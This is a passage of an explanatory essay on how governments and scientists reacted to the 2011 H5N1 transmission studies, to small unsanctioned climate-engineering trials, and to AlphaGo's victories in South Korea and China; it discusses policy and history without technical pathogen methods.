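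D. A. Henderson, who had directed the WHO's smallpox eradication campaign, also opposed publishing the details. In *The ultimate biological threat* (Henderson, 2012), he wrote that a strain as deadly as H5N1 and as contagious as pandemic flu would be like a biological weapon "unknown even in science fiction". Such warnings were themselves an attention hazard, because they showed anyone who wanted such a weapon where to look.

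The researchers' objections were mostly practical. Fouchier's group said its methods were not new and that other virologists could do similar experiments without the paper. It also said many people needed the details, including reference laboratories, vaccine companies, and the health services of the 16 countries and territories where the virus had appeared, among them Iran. It added that some laboratories might be working with viruses close to becoming airborne without knowing it. Kawaoka expected a "huge administrative burden" if scientists had to apply one by one, according to Medical Xpress' *Flu transmission work is urgent* (2012). He thought redaction would hinder legitimate researchers without stopping people who wished to do harm.

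The editors were willing to consider redacted papers only if the government found a way to give the full results to those who needed them. In March 2012, officials told the board that they had not found one. Without it, the board's plan could not work as intended, because redaction would also keep the details from the surveillance laboratories that had most use for them. Such arrangements did come later. For example, the sensitive parts of a 2025 study of AI protein design were released under restricted access.

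### The voluntary pause

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible between mammals and on work with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research could continue. CIDRAP counted 39 signatories, while the NSABB counted 36. NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also agreed to observe the pause.

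The researchers presented the pause mainly as time to explain their work. In their announcement, as summarised in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), they said that the benefits of the work needed clear explanation and referred to a "perceived fear" that the viruses might escape. Many of their critics already understood the benefits but doubted that they justified the risk.

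Fouchier acknowledged he and his colleagues were worried that a government might stop the work. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. The pause was therefore partly an attempt to avoid a stricter one imposed by a government.

The pause lasted about a year because the researchers extended it while authorities reviewed laboratory safety. By the autumn some flu scientists were losing patience. *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) called the work essential for pandemic preparedness and argued that some countries had met the safety conditions. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013 with a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, but not for work in the United States or American-funded work abroad, for which officials had still not settled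 the conditions. The US government issued new rules the following month, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

### The WHO and the sharing of virus samples

The WHO had a diplomatic problem as well as a scientific one. In May 2011, after four years of negotiations, its member states had adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries where dangerous flu viruses circulate send samples to laboratories abroad, and recipients share the benefits, such as vaccines. The laboratories must also collaborate with scientists in the countries the viruses came from. Sharing had been contentious since Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples, objecting that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford.

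On 30 December 2011 the WHO said that the new research must not undermine this agreement. Both groups had received their samples under an earlier arrangement, so they had not broken the new rules. But a country that had sent in a virus could read that foreign scientists had made such a virus more dangerous, and that an American committee was advising on who could see the methods. If governments stopped sending samples, surveillance would get worse, the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

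Fouchier's group used the same agreement, which survived the dispute, to argue against redaction. It wrote that withholding results from countries that share their viruses would be a major step backward. Publishing everything would have addressed the group's concern about who could see the results, but not the WHO's concern about what laboratories did with shared samples.

On 16 and 17 February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including some who had done or overseen the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They decided that redaction was impractical, partly because a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. They preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public. They also wanted the pause to continue.

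The group was not neutral, since some of its members had a stake in the answer. But American officials looked for an access system and failed to find one, which showed that the group was right about the practical difficulty.

### The board's reversal

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) record a unanimous vote to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some revision.

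Since December, Fouchier had clarified that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways, not when they caught it from each other, according to the NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). The board had also seen new evidence about viruses in the wild and received a classified security briefing.

The majority concluded that the papers would not soon enable anyone to make a highly lethal, airborne virus. They thought the findings might help surveillance, and feared that other countries would resent the United States for withholding them. The six who voted against Fouchier's paper thought it contained enough information to be misused soon. They also doubted that it would help surveillance, because wild viruses might evolve differently and watching for the laboratory changes could distract from more important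 ones. They considered existing surveillance too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

The board later reversed its advice, but its initial caution was reasonable because it believed Fouchier's virus was more dangerous than it turned out to be. It was harder to justify recommending redaction before anyone knew whether controlled access was possible.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The dispute had delayed publication of the details by roughly half a year.

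### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government could also block Fouchier's paper through export controls. It told him that sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, was an export under European rules on goods and knowledge with possible military uses, and required a licence. Fouchier at first said he would publish without one. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012.

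Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that scientists do not need such licences. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government, rejecting the argument that the paper fell under the rules' exemption for basic scientific research. That argument was awkward for researchers who had defended their work by citing its practical uses. In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling but did not decide whether scientists need such licences, because Fouchier already had his.

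The case barely delayed the paper, but it left Dutch scientists unsure whether a government could require permission before they sent a manuscript abroad. This uncertainty extended to work on other dangerous pathogens as well as flu. Export rules also gave governments more power than the American board had, since the board could only give advice.

### American rules from 2012 to 2026

The first new American policy came out on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. It covered 15 pathogens and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and seven kinds of experiment, such as those that make a pathogen more transmissible or change which species it infects. Government agencies had to find any such projects they funded, assess their risks and work with researchers to reduce them. If that was not enough, an agency could ask for redaction, classify the research or withdraw the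 money.

In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments that could make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to pause. The announcement followed a series of mistakes at federal laboratories that summer. A CDC laboratory may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, another had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and staff on the NIH campus had found forgotten vials of smallpox.

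NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and added an extra stage of review for proposals to make viruses more dangerous, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported.

The government revised the rules again in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the revision responded to COVID-19 and to concerns about American-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan. It extended special review to more studies, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's oversight as too weak, gave the policy an A minus, and Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found that scientists who worried about impeding useful research were also largely optimistic. Lipsitch and two colleagues later defended the policy in an opinion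 piece described in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024).

The compromise barely took effect. In May 2025, the month it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. NIH's *Implementation Update* said the order overrode the 2024 policy, and the agency stopped accepting applications for such work. In June, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH told grant holders that it would end funding for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

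The order also called for a permanent policy within months, but the deadline passed without one. In September, Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research.

In July 2026, the U.S. government finally published the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the frameworks of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It lists almost the same seven outcomes as the 2012 policy, but a project that once needed a risk plan can now get no federal money. The ban covers any biological agent, not just 15, if the research could have serious consequences for society. Less certain cases go to a new review body, which must confirm that they fall outside the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years. Purely computational work remains legal in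 most cases.

The 2011 experiments almost certainly could not receive American funding today. In January 2012, NIH's leaders said that understanding how flu viruses become pandemic threats was "vitally important to global health preparedness". In May 2025, the agency's new director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that gain-of-function research "does not protect us from pandemics".

According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), existing suspensions continue until agencies publish detailed guidance and the review body is in place. The review body was due by 18 October 2026, and guidance to research institutions by 17 November. NIH does not appear to have issued its guidance by early December. It has also drafted a separate laboratory safety policy covering all biohazards, and took comments on it until 19 October.

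### Which steps the ferret studies caused

The 2011 studies led directly to the dispute over publication, the voluntary pause and the Dutch licence demand. They had a weaker influence on later American rules.

| Step | Main cause | Part played by the 2011 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, March 2012 | the H5N1 dispute, building on proposals from 2007 | made it urgent |
| H5N1 funding rules, February 2013 | the H5N1 dispute | direct cause |
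| Funding pause, October 2014 | accidents at federal laboratories | had made this type of experiment controversial |
| Review framework, December 2017 | the need to replace the funding pause | indirect |
| Wider review, May 2024 | COVID-19 and the Wuhan experiments | background |
| Executive order and ban, 2025 and 2026 | COVID-19 and a change of government | background |

The March 2012 policy is the hardest to classify. The NSABB had proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research in 2007, so the government would probably have adopted some policy anyway. But the board said the new policy reflected the urgency of its recent discussions, and the government issued it just as the board was deciding what to do about the two papers.

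The 2014 accidents changed how people saw the earlier argument, though they did not involve ferret experiments, because supporters of the research had relied on the quality of laboratory safety and the accidents happened at some of the best-known laboratories in the country. Without the H5N1 dispute, the government might have responded only with stricter safety rules, without pausing particular experiments.

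COVID-19 was the main cause of the ban. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with animals or in a laboratory, but the suspicion of a laboratory origin was enough to create political support for stricter rules. A similar ban might well exist even if Fouchier and Kawaoka had never done their experiments.

### Did the reaction work against the researchers' aim?

The researchers wanted better preparation for a pandemic and argued that the restrictions hindered it. CIDRAP quotes Kawaoka as saying during the first pause that "our work remains urgent". How much the restrictions harmed preparation depends on how much transmission experiments help laboratories spot dangerous viruses and choose vaccines.

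There is some evidence that the ferret studies helped vaccine development. In 2014 Todd Davis and colleagues at the CDC reported comparing H5N1 viruses from Cambodia, where human cases had risen sharply the year before, with changes identified in the ferret studies. They said this had helped them choose a virus for a new candidate vaccine, which is very close to the use Kawaoka had described. But they published during the argument over the 2014 funding pause, when flu scientists had reason to stress the benefits. The deadly outbreak in Cambodia might also have led to a new candidate vaccine anyway.

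The outbreak of H5N1 in American dairy cattle, which officials confirmed in March 2024, provides weaker evidence. The CDC checked viruses from cattle and infected farm workers for known signs of adaptation to mammals. Researchers learned those signs from many studies, so it is hard to say how much the two from 2011 contributed. The outbreak also supports one of the NSABB minority's doubts. Genetic evidence suggests that the virus spread among cattle for months before anyone identified it, and knowing which changes to look for could not help until someone took samples from the cows.

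The effect of the pauses on research is also uncertain. When the funding pause ended in 2017, NIH's director, Francis Collins, said it had originally stopped 21 projects and the agency had exempted ten of them. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new policy, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. These figures don't show whether a vaccine came later or an outbreak went unnoticed because of the pauses.

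Critics of the experiments thought restraint was the right response. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the number of people a pandemic might kill and got an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. They also argued that safer kinds of research could provide much of the same benefit.

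Fouchier replied that the real risk was many times smaller, because the estimate used accident rates from ordinary laboratories and did not account for the extra precautions in his. This is a fair objection to the exact numbers, but the expected toll would be negligible only if the accident rate were extremely low, which is difficult to demonstrate in advance. The accidents of 2014 also suggest that formal precautions fail more often than their designers expect.

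Even the editors of *Nature*, who were considering Kawaoka's paper, wrote that the risks seemed to far outweigh the public health benefits, at least in the short term, and that there was no need to rush into more such work. Their editorial is excerpted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Nature* (2012).

The advice to redact was probably counterproductive for a few months, because it kept information from the laboratories that the researchers most wanted to reach. The first pause is harder to fault, because it stopped only one kind of H5N1 research and gave authorities a year to review laboratory safety. Officials also turned their attention away from the natural threat. Statements that winter repeatedly acknowledged that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but most of the decisions they announced were about manuscripts, access and laboratory rules. Fouchier's group had argued that "nature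 itself should be considered the prime bioterrorist", but people found the danger from its experiment more vivid.

The 2026 ban is the clearest example of a reaction that could damage preparedness, although the 2011 studies are only a distant cause of it. Its reach worries even people who want strict rules. Lipsitch said that in practice it could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology said that stopping some of the listed research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM 2026). Tuberculosis is a good example of the problem because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so experiments on it are unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

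Lipsitch's argument could still justify a narrower ban. If an experiment is more likely to start a pandemic than to help prevent one, stopping it protects the public and serves Fouchier and Kawaoka's stated aim, even though it ends the research they thought would achieve that aim.

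## Small climate-engineering trials and the bans that followed

Climate engineering, or geoengineering, means deliberately altering the Earth's systems on a large scale to counter climate change. Since 2007 a few small companies have tried or planned it with little official permission. Treaty bodies, the Mexican government and several American states responded with restrictions that could also affect scientists unconnected to the companies.

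The companies used two techniques. The first, ocean fertilisation, usually means adding iron to parts of the sea where plankton lack it. The plankton multiply and take up carbon dioxide. Most of that carbon escapes when the plankton rot or animals eat them, but some sinks into deep water and can stay there for centuries.

The other is stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of solar geoengineering. It would put reflective particles into the air about 20 kilometres up to send a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) notes that Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the world by roughly half a degree for about two years. The technique does not remove carbon dioxide, so the warming returns once the particles fall out.

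### Planktos and the ocean treaties

Scientists had been running iron trials at sea since 1993, mostly with a few tonnes of iron or less. In 2007 Planktos, an American company run by Russ George, announced plans to scatter up to 100 tonnes of iron dust over about 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, west of the Galápagos Islands. The company said it wanted to restore the plankton and sell credits for the carbon they absorbed.

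Planktos never released the iron. Environmental groups campaigned against the plan, the company could not raise enough money, and it gave up in February 2008. The treaty bodies were therefore reacting to an announcement and to the prospect of more companies like Planktos.

In May 2008 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty that almost every country has joined, but not the United States, asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a global system of control. They exempted small scientific studies in coastal waters. That October the parties to the London Convention and the London Protocol, two treaties on dumping at sea, resolved that ocean fertilisation should be allowed only for legitimate scientific research. Neither text was legally binding. In 2010 the parties to the biodiversity convention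 made a similar request about all climate engineering that might affect biodiversity, again with an exception for small, controlled studies.

The coastal exemption of 2008 was little use to oceanographers because most waters that lack iron are far from land. In January 2009, a German and Indian team was on its way to the Southern Ocean for an experiment called LOHAFEX when Germany's environment ministry objected that the experiment would breach the biodiversity decision. The research ministry suspended it, ordered risk reviews, and let it proceed about two weeks later. The team spread about six tonnes of iron over 300 square kilometres and found that little of the extra carbon sank.

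This is the clearest case of a restriction meant for commercial trials delaying a careful one. The delay was short, but the ship was already at sea, and a longer delay could have ended the experiment.

### The Haida Gwaii release

In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific, a few hundred kilometres off the islands of Haida Gwaii in western Canada. The company, whose chief scientist was Russ George, belonged to the village of Old Massett, which had lent it about 2.5 million Canadian dollars. The villagers wanted to restore their salmon, and the company hoped to cover the cost by selling carbon credits. The idea came partly from a 2008 volcanic eruption in Alaska, whose ash fed a plankton bloom two years before an unusually large salmon run.

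The iron release became public in October 2012. The Council of the Haida Nation, which represents the Haida people as a whole, condemned it, and Canadian officials investigated the company and searched its offices. Pink salmon catches were very large in 2013, but the company had no controlled comparison to show whether the iron was responsible.

A year after news of the Haida Gwaii release broke, the London Protocol parties adopted an amendment that would bind governments to allow ocean fertilisation only as research, with a permit and a prior assessment. It takes effect only once two thirds of the parties accept it, and by the mid-2020s only a handful of the fifty or so had done so. The release made the matter more urgent, but the parties had been discussing binding rules since 2008.

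After LOHAFEX, scientists ran no comparable open-ocean iron trials for more than a decade. The controversy and the disappointing results probably both discouraged funders, and nobody has separated the two effects.

### Make Sunsets in Mexico

In April 2022 Luke Iseman, founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, released two weather balloons containing sulphur dioxide outside a camper van in Baja California, according to *How two weather balloons led Mexico to ban solar geoengineering* (Garrison, 2023). Popular Science's *Mexico bans solar geoengineering tests after US startup’s unsanctioned ‘science project’* reports that they held less than 10 grams of the gas. A commercial airliner releases far more, according to the MIT Climate Portal's *The flawed logic of rushing out extreme climate interventions* (2023).

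The launch showed very little about the technique. Nobody tracked or recovered the balloons, so nobody knows whether they reached the stratosphere. Gizmodo reported that Iseman later spoke of a single balloon, and the company promised to end its operations in Mexico "if there were any".

Iseman wanted to cool the planet as a business. Carabajal, Santi and colleagues, in *No Governance Is Governance*, describe the company's aim as "doing" solar geoengineering, not "learning" about it. According to an article republished by Portside, it sold "cooling credits" at $10 each and promised that each gram released would offset the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Carabajal and colleagues point out that the sulphur is gone after about a year but the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Before Mexico reacted, Iseman described the launch as partly a provocation. He had planned three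 more flights for January 2023, each carrying 10 to 500 grams, according to Biermann (2023).

Mexico's environment ministry and its science council, Conacyt, responded on 13 January. Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023) complained that the company had given no notice and had not sought consent from the government or nearby communities. The statement promised a strategy to prohibit such experiments but did not announce a law. It cited the 2010 biodiversity decision as a moratorium still in force, without mentioning the exception for small studies.

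Newspapers reported a ban, but the ministry had set no date for one by the end of March, according to The Jakarta Post (2023). On 20 April, officials were still drafting the strategy and studying its legal basis, according to Conacyt's *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática* (2023). The officials said that Mexico would not allow the experiments because any such project needed the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous communities whose land it used. Taken literally, that reason would not rule out an experiment that had their consent.

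No binding rule appears to have followed by December 2026. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said Mexico had banned Make Sunsets and then had to correct itself, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*.

Mexico's announcement still led Make Sunsets to say within days that it would stop operating there, according to E&E News' *Startup halts geoengineering operation in Mexico*. But in February 2023 the company launched balloons near Reno, Nevada, so Mexico had moved the activity without ending it. The publicity may even have helped the two-person company, which needed customers to have heard of it.

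### The American bans

Tennessee became the first American state to ban solar geoengineering in April 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law forbids releasing substances into the air "for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, weather, climate, or intensity of sunlight". Breaking it is a felony with a fine of up to $100,000. In Tennessee the offence is a misdemeanour with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to SkyLedger's *Legislation Tracker*, a campaign website.

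Make Sunsets probably played only a small part in these laws. Rhode Island legislators had proposed geoengineering bills in the 2010s, years before the company existed. Hester and Segall trace much of the support for the laws to the false "chemtrails" theory, which holds that aircraft trails contain toxic chemicals that the government or hidden organisations spray deliberately. About a tenth of Americans believe it, and anti-vaccination groups have coordinated campaigns for state bans. The company's balloons did give legislators a real example of geoengineering, which the chemtrails theory lacked. Hester and Segall also think many people are reasonably worried about private companies intervening in the atmosphere without permission.

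The people most affected so far had no connection with solar geoengineering. Florida requires public airports to report monthly on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment, and runs a website where residents can report suspicious activity in the sky. Hester and Segall found no documented violations, since nobody had been doing what the law banned. Broad bans could also restrict cloud seeding, an older practice of releasing particles into clouds to produce rain or snow. Five states with enacted or proposed bans have their own seeding programmes.

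Most bills have failed. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, including those against cloud seeding. In the 2026 sessions, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills and passed one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*. New Hampshire's House also adopted a resolution opposing geoengineering (Citizens Count, *HR 35 (2026)*, 2026), but a one-chamber resolution cannot prohibit anything.

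There is no federal ban. The Clear Skies Act, a 2025 bill to criminalize weather modification and climate engineering, did not become law. A 1972 law requires people who modify the weather to report it, but it gives the government no power to stop them. The EPA (2025) demanded information from Make Sunsets in April 2025 and later said it was reviewing its powers, but by July 2026 it had issued no rules on solar geoengineering.

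An unwelcome surprise does not always lead to a ban. In the summer of 2026, the company Rainmaker surprised residents of Homer, Alaska, with cloud-seeding tests. On 20 October, the local government, the Kenai Peninsula Borough, responded by requiring anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose the plan and get a permit, or face a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) calls this the leading model in the world, but Segall, who wrote it, had proposed a similar law with Hester, so the praise is not independent.

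Make Sunsets was still in business in early December, with 13 months of cash left, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026).

### Did the bans stop more careful research?

Two well-known university projects ended in 2024, but for other reasons.

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was meant to release up to about two kilograms of material, probably chalk dust, from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved. That is many times what Iseman released, but still too little to have a significant physical effect. The team planned to test the balloon over northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing anything. Early that year the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, asked Harvard to cancel the project (UNAM, *Resistencia logra clausura de proyecto de geoingeniería*). Swedish environmental groups joined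 the protest, and the project's own advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted the Swedish public. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced the end of SCoPEx in March 2024.

The decisive setback for SCoPEx therefore came a year before Iseman's launch. According to an opinion piece in Sur, SCoPEx and science fiction inspired Make Sunsets, so if anything, the earlier project influenced the later one. The hostility after 2022 may have made SCoPEx harder to revive, but there is no good evidence that it did.

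In April 2024, a University of Washington team began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The team was studying marine cloud brightening, which would make low clouds over the sea reflect more sunlight. City officials halted the work within weeks because they had not known about it. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk, and California had no ban on such experiments, but the city council voted unanimously in June against letting the work resume.

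The Federation of American Scientists says the council objected to the lack of notice rather than the idea. This explanation suits the federation's support for regulated research, but the consultants' findings make it plausible. The bans may have had an indirect effect here if researchers who feared a hostile public kept quiet and then looked as if they had something to hide.

Florida's ban covers releases meant to change the temperature or the sunlight, so it does not apply to computer modelling. A researcher who released a few grams only to measure them could argue that the law did not apply, but few universities would want to risk a felony charge to test that argument. Computer modelling has also continued in Mexico. UNAM's article criticizes the Degrees Initiative, which funds solar geoengineering research in developing countries, for paying for a study at one of the university's own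 institutes.

Outdoor trials were rare before any state ban. In 2012 a British team cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon, partly because of a patent dispute. The research-information group SRM360 lists 14 completed, cancelled or planned outdoor experiments between 2008 and 2028, and only three were complete by August 2026, according to the federation. Funding has continued, and in 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor trials. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) cites two former officials who said American and European policymakers are more interested in solar geoengineering than they admit in public.

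### The unilateralist's curse

Many scientists could have released a few grams of sulphur dioxide before 2022 and chose not to. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) why such restraint may not be enough to prevent a release. When several people with the same goal can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it. The more people who can act, the more likely someone is to make this mistake.

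Suppose 20 groups could each launch a balloon, and any launch would provoke a ban that cost every group $100,000 in lost research. Each group decides independently and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that a launch would help. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. The groups would then lose $2 million in total, even if 19 of them judged correctly. If they launched only when a majority was in favour, the chance of this mistake would be close to zero.

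"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that people who could each act alone give weight to what the others think, for example by voting or deferring to the group. Someone who cannot consult the others can still ask why none of them has acted. Flu researchers did something similar when they agreed to pause their experiments in 2012, but they were a small field with shared funders, whereas Iseman needed no laboratory or grant.

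The unilateralist's curse only partly fits Make Sunsets, because it describes people who share a goal but disagree about the facts. Iseman was also selling credits, so he stood to gain from a launch even if it harmed solar geoengineering research as a whole, and better information might not have stopped him. People's errors are also correlated in practice, because they read the same papers, so someone is less likely to act than in the example.

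Someone can provoke a government with only a balloon and a press interview, but cooling the planet alone would be much harder. Rogue actors are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature, according to The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026).

A useful experiment can also be wrongly blocked. If 20 bodies must all approve it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, it will be blocked 64 per cent of the time. Supporters of SCoPEx could say it was blocked in this way. But asking for consent is pointless if a refusal doesn't count, and the Saami Council may have refused because it had different values, not because it had made a mistake.

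### The case for the bans

Many opponents of solar geoengineering think Mexico reacted correctly. The campaign organisation ETC Group welcomed the decision in *Mexico sets a global precautionary example by stopping solar geoengineering experiments* (2023), noting that the company had no permits and no consent from Indigenous peoples. The Center for International Environmental Law argued that a cheap quick fix helps the fossil fuel industry, and that nobody could govern the technology safely. Mexico's government added that large-scale use could cause droughts in the tropics, damage the ozone layer and harm some regions more than others. On this view, nobody learned anything about the climate from the balloons, and their only value was to alert governments before a larger company arrived.

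Even some people who want more research accept part of this. Carabajal and colleagues consider the launch unjustified and want rules that involve the public. David Keith, a leading solar geoengineering researcher who helped start SCoPEx, called Make Sunsets a "theater piece", but added that stunts can change minds. He also argued that a ban would be unenforceable. Iseman said in 2023 that he would welcome clearer regulation, but this was after Mexico had reacted, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted when he launched.

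The opponents have a strong case on consent and on the sale of credits for an effect that nobody measured. Their case against all outdoor experiments is weaker. A release of a few grams or kilograms cannot cause a drought, and some of the harms they fear, such as damage to the ozone layer, depend on chemistry that small trials could help to measure. Their best reply is that small trials build support for larger ones, which a government might find hard to refuse once companies have invested in them. A permit system could address that concern if officials were willing to reject larger trials, but no official has yet had to decide on one.

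## AlphaGo and the national AI plans of South Korea and China

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government said it would spend 1 trillion won on artificial intelligence. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player. That July the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

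DeepMind had not asked either government for a policy, but commentators often say that the AlphaGo matches caused both national AI plans. For South Korea, the timing alone is strong evidence of this. China's plan is harder to attribute to the matches because much of it existed before Ke Jie played AlphaGo.

### What DeepMind showed and what it wanted

Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. The match against Lee Sedol was played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a prize of $1 million, and AlphaGo won four of the five games. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), called it a milestone that had come a decade earlier than many people predicted.

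Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago and was one of the four arts expected of a Chinese scholar (Hassabis 2016, *AlphaGo*). One of its greatest living players was Korean and another was Chinese, so their defeats by a Western company's program were national news in their home countries.

DeepMind's stated aims concerned research and Go. After the Seoul match, it wrote on Google's blog that it had wanted to test AlphaGo's limits. It held the second event in Wuzhen, China, with the China Go Association and the Chinese government. Hassabis and Fan (2017) wrote in *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players* that the aim was to explore the game with Chinese players and discuss with Chinese experts how AI could help solve other problems. Afterward, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that AlphaGo would retire from competition and promised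 a paper on its methods. They hoped other developers would "pick up the baton" and build strong Go programs.

So DeepMind wanted others to imitate at least its Go programs. It did not say whether it wanted governments to spend more or less on AI.

### South Korea's trillion won

On 14 March, the day before the last game of the AlphaGo match, South Korea's trade ministry met experts and promised to raise its yearly funding for AI research on robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion to 20 billion won, according to ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *The AI economy* reported that the science ministry pledged 30 billion won for AI research.

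The government announced the larger plan on 17 March, saying it would spend 1 trillion won, or about $840 million, by 2020. President Park Geun-hye called AlphaGo a wake-up call at a meeting that HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* described as hastily arranged. Samsung, LG, Hyundai and three other large companies agreed to join a new research centre.

Only about a quarter of the money in South Korea's plan was new. In *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study of priorities for AI spending, Lee Dong-wook (2016) of the state institute that evaluates Korean research programmes projected what the government would have spent without the plan. The government had budgeted 135.2 billion won for 2016, and modest growth would have brought the 2016–2020 total to 744.1 billion. The plan therefore added roughly 260 billion. About a third of the baseline was brain research,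 so the share of new money depends partly on what counts as AI.

Lee Dong-wook wrote that ministries and companies were competing for the funds, and that some had relabelled existing projects as AI. His figures show why AlphaGo came as a surprise. Machine learning, the kind of AI behind the program, received only 2.9 billion won in 2016, about 2 per cent of the budget. The experts he surveyed ranked it the most important core technology, and he recommended giving it a large part of the extra money. AlphaGo thus gave officials a reason to change which research they funded as well as how much they spent.

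Some of this was already on the way before the match. The World Economic Forum had made the "fourth industrial revolution", a label for economic change driven by AI and related technologies, a theme of its January 2016 meeting. According to JST Asia and Pacific Research Center's *Korean Science and Technology in the era of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, the phrase became important in South Korean policy after that meeting, and AlphaGo then very quickly made it popular. ETNews reported that the science ministry had decided to speed up its AI work, which suggests that officials had already begun some of it. It is also very unlikely that they designed a five-year programme with six corporate partners in two days.

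An economist at Hanyang University told the New Zealand Herald that the government had paid little attention to AI before the match. The 2016 budget suggests he exaggerated, but he was right that attention increased afterward. The new research institute opened in October 2016 and a broader national plan followed in December, according to *국내외 AI 정책 방향과 시사점* (공, 2017), a presentation by a South Korean software policy researcher. AlphaGo almost certainly determined when the government announced its first plan and probably accounts for most of the additional money.

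### China's plan of July 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The targets below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The "core" industry makes general AI technology, such as chips and basic software, while related industries apply it in products such as smart vehicles.

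| Year | Technical aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | lead the world in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | be the world's main centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

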